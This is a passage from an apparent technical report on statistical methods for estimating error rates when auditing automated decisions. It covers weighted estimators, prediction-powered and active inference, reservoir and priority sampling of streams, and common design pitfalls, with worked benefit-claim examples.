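Datta and Polson compare Basu's example with a later one that seems to favor the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Robins and Ritov devised the later example in 1997, and Larry Wasserman simplified it in 2004. In it, there are so many types of case that a sample misses most of them, and each type has an unknown error rate and a known selection probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased and needs no information about the unseen types. Wasserman argued that Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with the data through a model, would do badly because their calculations ignore the selection probabilities.

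In response, Li proposed a Bayesian estimator that amounts to

(errors found + 1)/(reviews + 2),

with no weights at all. Datta and Polson simulated 1,000 types, 100 sampled cases, and selection probabilities from 1% to 99% that were unrelated to the error rates. When the error rates ranged from 60% to 90%, the root mean squared error was 17.6 percentage points for Horvitz–Thompson, 8.5 for Hájek and 6.1 for Li. When they ranged from 10% to 40%, it was 10.8, 8.6 and 6.0. This fits the earlier comparison, in which Hájek's advantage shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer.

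Li's estimator does better here only because the selection probabilities are unrelated to the outcomes. When they are related, as Datta and Polson also show, it converges to the wrong value as the sample grows. A risk-weighted audit relates them deliberately. With the Neyman split in the benefits example, Li's formula gives an error rate of about 1.7% instead of 0.46%. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) therefore still describes such problems as easy for a statistician who uses the Hájek estimator and almost impossible for a strictly subjective Bayesian.

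A Bayesian can do better by letting the model depend on the selection probabilities. Ghosh proposed grouping cases with similar probabilities and using each group's average probability in the weights. In Datta and Polson's simulation with related probabilities, the Hájek version of this method had the smallest mean squared error of the four estimators compared. Christopher Sims went further and suggested estimating a separate error rate for each group. If an auditor's groups are the three score bands, Sims's approach comes close to Neyman's stratified estimate.

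## Predictions in the estimate, from the difference estimator to active inference

So far, this report has mostly used risk scores to choose which decisions reviewers see, but they can also be used in the estimate itself. Ratio estimation uses known amounts, such as pounds paid, in this way. The same idea works with any auxiliary score, meaning a number known for every decision before review, such as the system's own confidence or a second AI model's verdict.

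### The difference estimator

Let fᵢ be a prediction of yᵢ, for example the probability that decision i is wrong. The difference estimator of the error rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the first sum covers all decisions and the second only the reviewed ones. The first term is the rate an auditor would report by trusting the predictions. The second uses the reviews to estimate how far off the predictions are. Over repeated draws it averages (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the whole population, so the predictions cancel and the estimate averages p. This works for any predictions at all, as long as they don't depend on which decisions the auditor happened to draw.

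Under Poisson sampling, the variance is

V = (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

summed over the population. This is the Horvitz–Thompson variance with yᵢ − fᵢ in place of yᵢ. Accurate predictions leave small differences and so a small variance. Wrong predictions leave large ones, which add variance but no bias. Suppose a broken model predicts that every decision in the benefits example is wrong. With a uniform Poisson sample, the estimate would still average 0.46%, but its standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.15.

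*Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, a 1992 textbook by Carl-Erik Särndal, Bengt Swensson and Jan Wretman, is the standard account of these methods. In their regression estimator, the statistician fits a line or a larger model to the reviewed cases, using the selection weights, and replaces fᵢ with the fitted values. The fitted values depend on the sample, so the estimate has a slight bias, which shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. The ratio estimator is the special case in which the prediction is xᵢ times the estimated ratio. The weighted corrections then add up to zero, and only the first term remains.

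### A checker that is often wrong

Suppose a second AI model checks all 1,000,000 decisions in the benefits example. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct decisions, so it flags 3,680 of the 4,600 errors and 4,977 correct decisions. Counting flags would give an error rate of 0.87%, nearly double the true rate of 0.46%.

If the auditor sets fᵢ to 1 for flagged decisions and 0 for the others, the difference estimator removes this bias. But yᵢ − fᵢ is nonzero for 5,897 decisions (the false flags and the 920 missed errors), while yᵢ is nonzero for only 4,600. The variance per decision, which the auditor divides by the number of reviews, rises from 0.0046 to 0.0059.

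The auditor can do better by multiplying every prediction by a constant λ. The best value is the slope of a regression of outcomes on predictions,

λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f),

which here is 0.42. Only about 42% of flagged decisions are actually wrong, so the multiplier turns each flag into something close to a probability of error. The variance per decision falls to 0.0030.

| Use of the checker | Variance per decision | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
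|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0046 | 0.151 | 2,000 |
| In the estimate, in full | 0.0059 | 0.171 | 1,560 |
| In the estimate, times 0.42 | 0.0030 | 0.123 | 3,020 |
| As strata, with Neyman allocation | 0.0012 | 0.077 | 7,710 |

The auditor has to estimate λ, and a uniform sample of 2,000 contains only about 17 flagged decisions, but a rough value is enough. An error of 0.12 in λ, typical for a sample of this size, raises the variance by about 4%, and any λ between 0 and 0.85 gives a lower variance than ignoring the checker.

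In the last row, the auditor uses the flags to choose decisions instead, reviewing 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged ones. This is far more precise because it concentrates reviews where outcomes are uncertain. Using the flags in the estimate as well would not improve it, because the prediction is the same for every decision in a stratum. As in the low band earlier, reviewers would sometimes find no errors among the unflagged decisions. This would happen in about a fifth of months, and the interval would then be too narrow.

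### Prediction-powered inference and strata

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a model's predictions for a large dataset with a small set of human labels. For an average estimated from a uniform sample, PPI is the same as the difference estimator with λ = 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data. The PPI papers added methods for other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

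Stratified PPI, which Adam Fisch and colleagues published in 2024, chooses λ and the number of reviews separately for each stratum. The benefits example shows why this helps. Suppose the checker is equally accurate in all three score bands. In the high band, 95% of its flags are right, but in the low band, where errors are rare, only 14% are. The best values of λ are therefore about 0.92, 0.62 and 0.14 for the high, medium and low bands. Using 0.42 in every band would raise the low band's variance by more than a third compared with not using the checker, and using the flags in full would raise it fivefold.

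Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, work out how to choose the strata and divide the reviews. They had in mind randomised trials in which people score essays by hand, with a language model scoring every essay and people only a sample. Their results also cover a single average, such as an error rate. The estimator is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (N_h/n_h) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

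where the last two sums run over the strata and over the reviewed decisions in each. Its variance depends only on how much yᵢ − fᵢ varies within strata. The researcher may build the strata from the predictions themselves, as long as the human scores play no part in it.

When every stratum is sampled at the same rate, the gain over simple random sampling comes from differences between strata in average prediction error. The most useful strata therefore separate cases where the model is too harsh from cases where it is too lenient, even if true outcomes vary widely within each stratum. The researcher can also apply Neyman's rule with the standard deviation of yᵢ − fᵢ in place of that of yᵢ, which assigns more reviews to strata where the model's errors vary most. Mozer and colleagues expect a smaller gain from this step, because each extra review in one stratum means one fewer in another.

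When errors are rare, this second step can be the larger one. If the auditor uses the checker's flags in full, splitting the sample proportionally between flagged and unflagged decisions cuts the variance per decision from 0.0059 to 0.0030, and Neyman allocation cuts it further, to 0.0012. Sampling by score band also combines well with using the checker in the estimate. With the best multiplier in each band, Neyman's rule gives 155, 644 and 1,201 reviews, and the standard error is 0.089 points, compared with 0.110 for the best split without the checker. The low band gets more reviews than before because the checker helps least there.

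### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions both to choose cases and to estimate. Their estimator of an average is the difference estimator under Poisson sampling, and uniform probabilities turn it back into PPI. They treat the cases as random draws from an unlimited population, which gives the variance

V = (1/N) (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²(1/π − 1)]).

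An auditor who wants the error rate for one particular month can leave out the first term, which is tiny anyway when N is a million.

The best πᵢ is proportional to rᵢ, where rᵢ² is the expected value of (yᵢ − fᵢ)². This follows from the argument behind the square-root rule. If fᵢ is the true probability of error pᵢ, then rᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), as in Neyman's rule.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès suggest measuring uncertainty by 2 min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). This works reasonably well when many probabilities are near one half. When errors are rare, this measure is just 2pᵢ, and sampling in proportion to pᵢ is no more precise than sampling uniformly, so the auditor should sample in proportion to the square root of pᵢ instead.

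The method can also be worse than uniform sampling if the model's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, so *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) blends the two designs.

In a sequential version, the auditor goes through the cases in a fixed order, deciding each time whether to review, and can update the model along the way. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, let the auditor pick the next case from everything still unreviewed. If the auditor draws decision j with probability qⱼ, the estimate from that round is

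(1/N) [Σ yᵢ + Σ fᵢ + (yⱼ − fⱼ)/qⱼ],

where the first sum covers the decisions reviewed earlier and the second all the others. The final estimate averages these over the rounds. It is unbiased if the auditor settles the predictions and probabilities for each round before seeing that round's result. The proof that the intervals work in large samples also requires a minimum probability for every remaining decision. On eight datasets, this method was more efficient than the fixed-order version in the vast majority of settings, but Wu and colleagues also found cases where adapting the design hurt, and PPI or plain uniform sampling did better. A benefits audit that finds only a few dozen errors a month probably gives a model too little to learn from to justify this machinery.

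### Scores from the system under audit

An estimate of a system's error rate can use the system's own scores. The difference estimator stays unbiased even if those scores are badly wrong, but two practices can cause problems.

One problem is using the same score for selection and prediction when the system makes confident errors. If the true probability of error is p and the score is f, the expected squared difference is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². Suppose the system gives a type of claim a 0.1% chance of error when 10% of those claims are wrong. Applying the square-root rule to the scores then sets the review rate for these claims at a tenth of what it should be. With the benefits example's Neyman split, each error found among them would add about 780 to the estimated total, and most months' samples might contain no such errors.

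Retraining is more dangerous because it can bias the estimate. Suppose the organisation retrains the system on this month's reviews and then uses the new scores to estimate this month's error rate. In the worst case, the system has memorised the reviewed decisions and predicts no errors elsewhere. Every yᵢ − fᵢ in the sample is then zero, so the correction is zero too. An auditor who found nine errors in a uniform sample would report nine for the entire month instead of about 4,500. The auditor should store the scores before drawing the sample. Scores from the retrained system are safe to use next month.

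An auditor may still want to fit a predictor to the current sample because no other reviews exist, and cross-fitting makes this possible. The auditor randomly divides all the decisions, reviewed or not, into, say, ten groups and predicts each group with a model fitted only to reviews from the other nine. Koomullil (2026) proves in *Counting Under Disagreement* that the estimate is then exactly unbiased under Poisson sampling, provided the same model predicts the reviewed and unreviewed decisions in a group.

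The estimate can still be biased when the number of reviews is fixed. Suppose two decisions, A and B, are both wrong and the auditor reviews one at random. The prediction for each is the result of the other's review, or zero if there was none. If the auditor reviews A, the prediction is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the estimated total is 0 + 1 + (1 − 0)/0.5 = 3. Reviewing B also gives 3, so the estimate is always one more than the true total of 2. Under Poisson sampling with probabilities of one half, the four possible samples give estimates of 0, 3, 3 and 2, which average exactly 2. In realistic samples the bias is usually negligible. Koomullil redrew a fixed-size sample of 651 cases 400 times, refitting the model each time, and found no bias distinguishable from chance.

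### Eight predictors and one total

The sample in that simulation comes from the most detailed recent test of these methods on administrative records. Koomullil set out to estimate how much private grant money American universities received for research from 2020 to 2024. The tax filings list 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion, each with a short statement of purpose. Many grants share the same wording, so there are only 121,070 distinct texts. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled every text. Three people independently labelled the 651 sampled texts, then met to agree on labels for the 152 on which they had disagreed.

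The sampling design combines several methods described earlier. It has six strata based on how the three language models voted, PPS sampling by dollars within each, and a take-all group that includes the largest research grants.

Eight predictors built from the machine labels gave uncorrected research totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the same human sample, the totals ranged only from $13.4 billion to $13.8 billion. The human sample alone gave $13.45 billion, with an interval from $12.7 billion to $14.2 billion, and adding the predictions did not make the estimate much more precise. Using the rule-based classifier in full widened the interval by about a third, and its best multiplier was only 0.15.

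The best predictor, a statistical model that combined all four machine labels with features of the text, narrowed the interval by only 3% to 5%, because the strata already contained most of its information, as with the checker's flags. Koomullil simulated other designs with 651 texts to confirm this. The same predictor reduced the variance by a factor of about 7 in a simple random sample, 2.9 in a sample drawn in proportion to dollars without strata, and 1.1 in the design used. These simulations drew the true labels from the predictor's own probabilities, which favours it, and the figure of 7 is uncertain by nearly 3 either way. An auditor who can stratify by the predictions before sampling may therefore gain little from also using them in the estimate, though one who already has a uniform sample may gain a lot.

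The human labels mattered more than any of this. Treating a single reader's labels as the truth gave a corrected total of $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion or $14.0 billion, depending on the reader. That spread is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, and changing the sampling design or the predictor would not reduce it.

### A two-phase review plan

Koomullil also tested how an office should allocate a small number of reviews if it starts with no reviews. The 651 labelled texts served as the population, and a computer revealed a text's label only when the plan selected that text. The simplest plan draws 100 texts in proportion to the dollars they represent. Its root mean squared error was $2.35 billion, on a total of $13.85 billion.

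The two-phase plan draws the first 25 texts in the same way and fits a predictor to them. It then chooses the other 75 with probabilities based half on dollars alone and half on dollars times predicted uncertainty, √(f(1 − f)). The 25 labels used for fitting count towards the budget of 100. The error fell 42%, to $1.36 billion, and the 95% interval contained the true total 94% of the time. With 200 labels, the error fell 51%.

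It is unclear how far this result carries over to other audits. When the office chose the predictor's settings from its own first 25 labels, the cut was still 42% if the jointly settled labels were taken as the truth, but between 9% and 36% if an individual reader's labels or the majority's were used instead. The cut nearly disappeared when the settings kept the predictor's output almost constant. The budget is also measured in labels rather than working time, and people may take longer to settle texts on which the predictor is unsure.

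The share based on dollars alone sets a floor on the selection probabilities, so no text becomes almost impossible to select just because the predictor is certain about it. Without the floor, a confident mistake has a large weight but almost no chance of selection, so most samples miss it and the calculated interval is too narrow. In a test with a well-fitted predictor and no floor, coverage fell from 94% at 100 labels to 91% at 150. A predictor that was nearly always certain, and that nobody had checked against human labels, did much worse, with coverage between 46% and 92% depending on the budget. At 100 labels, its error was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling by dollars.

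Koomullil also tried accepting the machine's confident labels as correct and reviewing only the rest, as some offices might prefer. One rule accepted labels covering 98% of the dollars, of which 2.6% were wrong. The interval allowed only for sampling error in the remainder, so it contained the true total at most 8% of the time.

### Carrying accuracy forward from an earlier audit

All the methods so far require new reviews for each period. Another approach avoids this by measuring a classifier's accuracy once and using it to correct the classifier's later counts.

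Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, describe such a system at Amazon. They want the share of customer attention, such as page visits, that goes to products with faulty information. Reviewers check a random sample at the start of a cycle and estimate a, the share of faulty products the classifier flags, and b, the share of sound products it flags. In later periods, the share of attention going to flagged products is R_raw, and the corrected estimate is

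R = (R_raw − b)/(a − b).

For the checker in the benefits example, this gives (0.87% − 0.5%)/(0.8 − 0.005) = 0.46%, the true error rate.

In simulated catalogues, adding up the attention on flagged products overstated the rate by as much as 350%. Sadinle and colleagues reduced the bias to about 6% or less by applying the correction at many classifier thresholds and taking the median. Resampling the audit data gave intervals that covered the true rate close to 95% of the time. But the share of faulty products in these catalogues started at 10% to 30%, and small mistakes in b matter far more when errors are rare. In the benefits example, if a uniform audit of 2,000 decisions supplied a and b, later estimates would have a standard error of about 0.21 points under Sadinle and colleagues' variance formula, even if the checker's accuracy never changed. A new uniform audit would have a standard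 error of 0.15 points. The mistakes in a and b also carry over from month to month, so averaging the estimates over a year does not remove them.

The method assumes that a and b stay the same, but they can change even if the checker does not. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2.3% of correct decisions on housing claims and 0.3% on others. If housing claims are a tenth of the stream, the average false-flag rate is 0.5%. If their share doubles, the average rises to 0.7%, and the corrected estimate rises from 0.46% to about 0.71% although the true error rate has not changed.

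Statisticians call such a change in the mix of cases covariate shift. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that corrections with fixed error rates are biased when it occurs, and that this bias grows with the size of the shift. They propose multicalibrated scores instead. A score is calibrated if, among decisions scored at 10%, for example, 10% are wrong on average. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within groups defined by the features of the case, such as housing claims. The auditor can then average the scores over the new mix of cases. Linder and colleagues found that this greatly reduced bias in estimates of employment across American states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. However, the calibration data must cover the features that may change.

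Multicalibration instead requires that cases with the same features keep the same chance of error. In the bad month of the benefits example, the low band's error rate rises from 0.1% to 1% with no change in the scores. Averaging scores calibrated on earlier months would still give an overall error rate of 0.46%. Correcting the checker's flags would give the true rate, 1.18%, if the checker still caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that this correction stays unbiased when only the share of right answers changes. The simulations in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) illustrate that each technique for keeping estimates accurate on new data depends on its own assumption about what stays the same, and that classifier outputs can't show which assumption holds without new labels.

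Amazon plans to repeat the audit, monthly at first, and lengthen the cycle if tests repeatedly find no change in a or b. These tests have little power when errors are rare. Two uniform audits with about nine errors each would usually fail to detect a fall in the checker's catch rate from 80% to 60%. False flags are easier to monitor. In the housing example, the share of flags that are right falls from 43% to 35%, and reviewing 200 flagged decisions would detect this about six times in ten. The errors that the checker has stopped catching are among the unflagged decisions, where the auditor would need to review thousands to find a handful.

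## Drawing the sample as decisions arrive, from 1985

Most of the designs so far assume that the auditor has the month's complete list of decisions, with their scores, before drawing the sample. The auditor can often wait for that list, but not if reviewers have to check a refusal before it takes effect, or if the organisation deletes the evidence after a few days. In those cases, the auditor has to choose while decisions are still arriving, with a fixed number of reviewers and without knowing how many more decisions will come or what their scores will be.

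### Poisson selection with a logged probability

Poisson sampling works in a stream without changes. When a decision arrives, a computer sets πᵢ from the data available at that moment and makes the random draw. It stores πᵢ, the score and the model version with the decision.

The number of reviews still varies, but its variance can't exceed its average, so with 2,000 expected reviews the standard deviation is at most √2,000, or about 45. The number of decisions is usually harder to predict. At a fixed rate of 0.002, a month with 1,200,000 decisions instead of 1,000,000 produces about 2,400 reviews. If the auditor stops at 2,000, roughly the last 200,000 decisions have no chance of selection.

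It is better to adjust the rate along the way. If 900 reviews are left and the auditor expects 600,000 more decisions, the new rate is 0.0015. The estimate stays unbiased because the computer still fixes each decision's probability before drawing its random number. Without such adjustments, an auditor can also finish the month with unused reviews. To prevent this in their comparisons, Wu and colleagues added two rules from Zrnic and Candès to the fixed-order method, one that keeps use of the budget steady and one that periodically makes up for underuse. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) limits each probability to what the remaining budget allows. An auditor should also keep a reserve. If the forecast of decisions is right, planning for 1,900 reviews leaves about a 1% chance of needing more than 2,000.

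An auditor who always rounds down will never review batches that are too small. For example, a batch of 150 decisions at a rate of 0.002 should get 0.3 reviews, which rounds down to zero. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which concerns experts checking labels on batches of biological cells, uses random rounding instead. In this example, that means one review in 30% of batches and none in the others.

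Ordinary code should generate the random numbers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked AI models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose 17 of 1,008 requests. All 17 were among the 18 whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range, so anyone who controlled the ID numbers could have avoided review. Three other models chose too few requests. All four models followed a random number almost perfectly when given one.

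Software engineers already log probabilities in this way. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* is part of an open standard for recording how requests move through computer systems. These systems produce far more records than anyone wants to store, so engineers keep only a sample. Each sampled record carries a threshold that gives its selection probability, and so its weight. A record kept for another reason has no defined weight.

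### Reservoir sampling

Some auditors need an exact number of reviews. Vitter's *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985) studies how to draw a random sample of n records from a magnetic tape of unknown length in a single pass. The simplest method, which Vitter credits to Alan Waterman, puts the first n records in a reservoir. Each later record, numbered t + 1, enters with probability n/(t + 1) and replaces a record chosen at random from the reservoir.

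This gives every record the same chance. Suppose that after t records, each is in the reservoir with probability n/t. The next record evicts any particular one with probability 1/(t + 1), so an old record's chance becomes

(n/t) × t/(t + 1) = n/(t + 1),

the same as the new record's. Vitter's own algorithm gives the same kind of sample but runs faster, because it draws at random how many records to skip before the next one enters.

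The drawback for an audit is that the reservoir drops some records after selecting them. On average n(1 + ln(N/n)) records enter it, which in the benefits example is about 14,400. If reviewers started on each case as it entered, they would do seven times the planned work, so they have to wait until the month ends. Vitter proved that no one-pass method can avoid dropping selected records when the length is unknown. The stream might stop after any decision, so to be sure of 2,000 reviews even if only 2,000 decisions arrive, the auditor must select all of the first 2,000 and can only make room for later ones by dropping some.

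Shorter periods reduce the delay. A separate reservoir of 100 cases for each of 20 working days lets reviewers start on that day's cases every evening. It also makes each day a stratum, with its own count of decisions and weight.

### The weighted reservoir

In 2006, Pavlos Efraimidis and Paul Spirakis published a reservoir method that gives some cases a higher chance of selection than others. Each case has a size s, such as the square root of its probability of error. Computer scientists call s a weight, but it is not the weight used in the estimate. A computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each case, calculates the key u^(1/s), and keeps the n cases with the largest keys. Pinterest uses a weighted reservoir to sample content for review.

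Suppose five decisions arrive and the auditor can review two. The sizes 10, 3 and 1 for the high, medium and low bands roughly follow the square-root rule. The last column is for priority sampling, described below.

| Decision | Band | Size s | Random number u | Key u^(1/s) | Priority s/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 1 | 0.62 | 0.620 | 1.6 |
| B | Medium | 3 | 0.41 | 0.743 | 7.3 |
| C | Low | 1 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 1.2 |
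| D | High | 10 | 0.12 | 0.809 | 83.3 |
| E | Medium | 3 | 0.30 | 0.669 | 10.0 |

A and B fill the reservoir. C's key is larger than A's, so C replaces A, and D then replaces B. E's key is smaller than both C's and D's, so the final sample is C and D. D is selected even though its random number, 0.12, is the lowest of the five, because its size raises its key to 0.809.

The inclusion probabilities are not proportional to size. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives an example in which an auditor picks two of four cases with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 2. The largest case enters the sample with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.433, whereas proportional probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.4. An auditor who wrongly used 0.8 would undercount errors in the largest case by 12.5% on average. In the benefits example, where no decision has more than about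 a 1.3% chance of entering the sample, the same mistake changes the high band's weights by less than half a percent. The mistake matters more when harm scores make a few decisions very likely to enter.

An older plan by Chao, which Efraimidis also describes, does give proportional probabilities. A new case enters with probability n times its share of the total size so far and replaces a case chosen at random. If that product exceeds 1, the case is guaranteed a place at first but can lose it once the total has grown enough.

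### Priority sampling and usable probabilities

The weighted reservoir's exact inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate because they depend on the sizes of all the cases, but the auditor can avoid calculating them by storing one extra number. Duffield, Lund and Thorup developed this method in *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums* for internet traffic, where a few transfers carry most of the data. Each case gets the priority s/u. The auditor keeps the n cases with the highest priorities and stores the next highest priority as a threshold τ. Each selected case gets the weight max(1, τ/s).

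To see why this works, fix the random numbers of every case but one, and let τ′ be the n-th highest priority among those cases. The remaining case enters the sample if its priority s/u is above τ′, which happens with probability min(1, s/τ′). If it enters, τ′ becomes the stored threshold τ, so its weight is one divided by that probability. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever the other random numbers are, and so right on average overall.

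Priority sampling selects D and E from the five decisions above, and B's priority of 7.3 is the threshold. D's usable probability is 1, so its weight is 1. E's usable probability is 3/7.3 = 0.41, so its weight is 2.4. If both decisions are wrong, the estimate is 3.4 errors among the five.

The same argument gives usable probabilities for the weighted reservoir. If t is the largest key among the cases not selected, a selected case has probability 1 − t^s. In the example, t is 0.743, so the probability is 0.257 for C and 0.949 for D. *What you can do with Coordinated Samples* (2012) calls this technique rank conditioning and uses it to treat each case as if Poisson sampling had selected it.

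Duffield and colleagues also proved that the estimates for different cases are uncorrelated when the sample has at least two cases, so the auditor can use the Poisson variance formula with the usable probabilities. Duffield and colleagues conjectured that no unbiased method with n cases has a smaller total variance than priority sampling with n + 1. Mario Szegedy proved this in 2006, and *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* (Daliri, Freire and colleagues, 2023) gives a much shorter proof of a tight limit on the variance. *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums* (Cohen, Duffield and colleagues, 2008) presents a method with the lowest possible average variance for a fixed sample size. These results apply to estimates of total size. An auditor estimates errors, which the sizes predict only loosely, so the choice between these methods matters little in the benefits example.

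### Adaptive thresholds

*Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation* (Ting, 2018) generalised this approach. Each case gets a random number Rᵢ from a known distribution Fᵢ and enters the sample if Rᵢ is below a threshold. Even if the threshold changes with the data, Fᵢ evaluated at the threshold can still serve as the case's inclusion probability. The main condition is that the threshold must not depend on the random numbers of the selected cases.

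One of Ting's examples breaks this condition. Suppose the auditor reviews cases in order of their random numbers and stops once the calculated error of the estimate is small enough. The stopping point then depends on which cases happened to come first, so the usual weights no longer guarantee an unbiased estimate. (Confidence sequences do allow an auditor to stop whenever the results look clear.)

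Ting also shows how to stratify when nobody knows in advance how many strata there will be. Each new stratum starts with a threshold that admits every case. When the sample exceeds its limit, a computer lowers the threshold of the stratum with the most sampled cases relative to its share of the stream, until one case drops out. An auditor could use this when new types of claim appear during the month.

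The table compares the methods for a limit of 2,000 reviews.

| Method | Number of reviews | Memory needed while sampling | Inclusion probability | Earliest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson selection | Varies, standard deviation up to 45 | None beyond the log | Exact | Immediately |
| Plain reservoir | 2,000 | 2,000 cases and a count | Exact | End of period |
| Weighted reservoir | 2,000 | 2,000 cases, keys and a threshold | Usable, from the threshold | End of period |
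| Chao's plan | 2,000 | 2,000 cases and the total size | Exact | End of period |
| Priority sampling | 2,000 | 2,000 cases, priorities and a threshold | Usable, from the threshold | End of period |
| Adaptive thresholds | At most 2,000 | Up to 2,000 cases and the thresholds | Usable, from the thresholds | End of period |

Memory is rarely a constraint in an audit, since a million rows fit on a laptop. A stratified sample from the full list is simpler than any reservoir method if the organisation keeps every decision and its evidence until the end of the period. If reviewers must act before a decision takes effect, Poisson selection is the only method in the table that works.

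### What breaks the estimate

Organisations often lower the sampling rate when reviewers are busy, and the estimate goes wrong if nobody logs the change. Suppose half of the month's 1,000,000 decisions arrive in busy weeks, when 0.62% are wrong, and the rest in quiet weeks, when 0.30% are wrong. The organisation reviews decisions at a rate of 0.002 in quiet weeks and 0.001 in busy ones, so reviewers find about three errors in each half. If the auditor gives every error a weight of 500, the estimate averages about 3,050 errors instead of 4,600. With the correct weights of 500 for quiet weeks and 1,000 for busy ones, it averages 4,600.

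Reviewers may also fall behind after the sample is drawn. If they have time for only half of the backlog, a computer should pick that half at random, and the auditor should double the weights of the cases picked. If reviewers chose the cases themselves, they would leave the difficult ones unread. Similarly, under the OpenTelemetry standard, a later stage of sampling can lower a record's selection probability but never raise it.

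Later events can tempt an auditor to add cases to the sample. Suppose 20 claimants complain, and the auditor adds their decisions to a uniform sample with the usual weight of 500. If ten are wrong, they add 5,000 errors to the estimate, more than the true total for the month. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that a plain average of selectively audited cases can stay biased however many audits there are. Their method weights each audit by its probability and keeps some routine reviews.

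The auditor should set a default sampling probability in advance for the computer to use if the scoring software fails. When the scores arrive later, the auditor must keep the probability the computer actually used.

The same applies when the organisation updates its model during the month. Suppose a decision arrived in the high band, where the Neyman rate was 1.22%, and the new model puts it in the low band. Its weight is still 82, although recalculating from the new score would give about 780. The logged weights give a correct total for the month, but that total mixes two systems, so the auditor should also report each version separately. A change of version need not bias the estimates if the draw used only information available beforehand. In Koomullil's grant study, the machines labelled texts under one version of the instructions and people under a later one. The design remained valid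 because it depended only on the machine labels and the dollar amounts.

When one person receives several decisions, independent draws still give an unbiased estimate of the number of wrong decisions. But they don't show how many people received at least one wrong decision, because reviewers usually see only one of each person's decisions. To count those people, the auditor can give each person a single random number and review all or none of that person's decisions. This can make the estimated decision error rate less precise for the same number of reviews. If everyone has four decisions in the month and each person's decisions are either all right or all wrong, 2,000 reviews cover only 500 people, and the standard error of the decision error rate is twice what it would be with independent draws.

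A shared random number also works when sampling rates differ. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a website that samples 1 in 10 requests in its storage service and 1 in 1,000 in its cache service. Because both services use the same random number for a request, every request in the smaller sample is also in the larger one. An auditor could link initial decisions to later payments in the same way. The numbers should be secret so nobody can work out who will escape review.

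### Impact that becomes known later

The harm from a wrong decision may only become clear weeks later, for example when a claimant falls behind on rent. A two-phase design allows for this. In the first phase, a computer selects many decisions as they arrive and stores their evidence without reviewing it. In the second, the auditor uses what has happened since to choose which stored cases to review. A case's weight is one divided by the product of its two selection probabilities. Ting proved that applying one threshold rule after another in this way keeps the usable probabilities valid.

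Suppose the computer stores each of the 1,000,000 benefit decisions with probability 0.02 and keeps 20,000. A month later, 200 of them turn out to have had severe consequences. The auditor reviews all 200, giving each a weight of 50, and 1,800 of the other 19,800, giving each a weight of 550. A uniform sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 severe cases. If errors are equally common in both groups but do 100 times as much harm in the severe one, the two-phase design cuts the variance of the estimated total harm by 89%. It raises the standard error of the estimated number of errors by only 4%.

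Auditors can also use the first sample to answer questions that nobody thought of when it was drawn. Duffield and colleagues give the example of the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet. Once engineers knew what its traffic looked like, they could trace its history in records sampled before anyone identified it. An auditor who learns of a software fault in June could likewise estimate how many decisions it affected in March.

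But claimants wait longer for a correction. The auditor also has to measure the impact before any review changes it, and in the same way for every stored case.

Review results can arrive late too. If easy cases come back first, an estimate from the completed reviews will mostly describe easy cases. Ao and colleagues extended their confidence sequences to allow for delayed results.

### Combining periods with different rates

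To combine periods, the auditor adds each period's estimated errors and divides by the total number of decisions. Suppose reviewers find nine errors in a uniform sample of 2,000 from January's 1,000,000 decisions, and 40 in a sample of 4,000 from February's 400,000. The estimated totals are 4,500 and 4,000 errors, so the combined rate is 8,500/1,400,000, or 0.61%, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. Pooling the reviews would give 49/6,000, or 0.82%, because February had far more reviews per decision.

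The American unemployment insurance system has sampled over short periods for decades. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *PIIA 2024 Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a random sample of its payments every week and, since 2001, has also drawn one of its refusals. It records the number of benefit weeks paid, dollars paid and claims refused so that analysts can weight the samples. The states used the same design for their 2025 cases, under the department's guidance.

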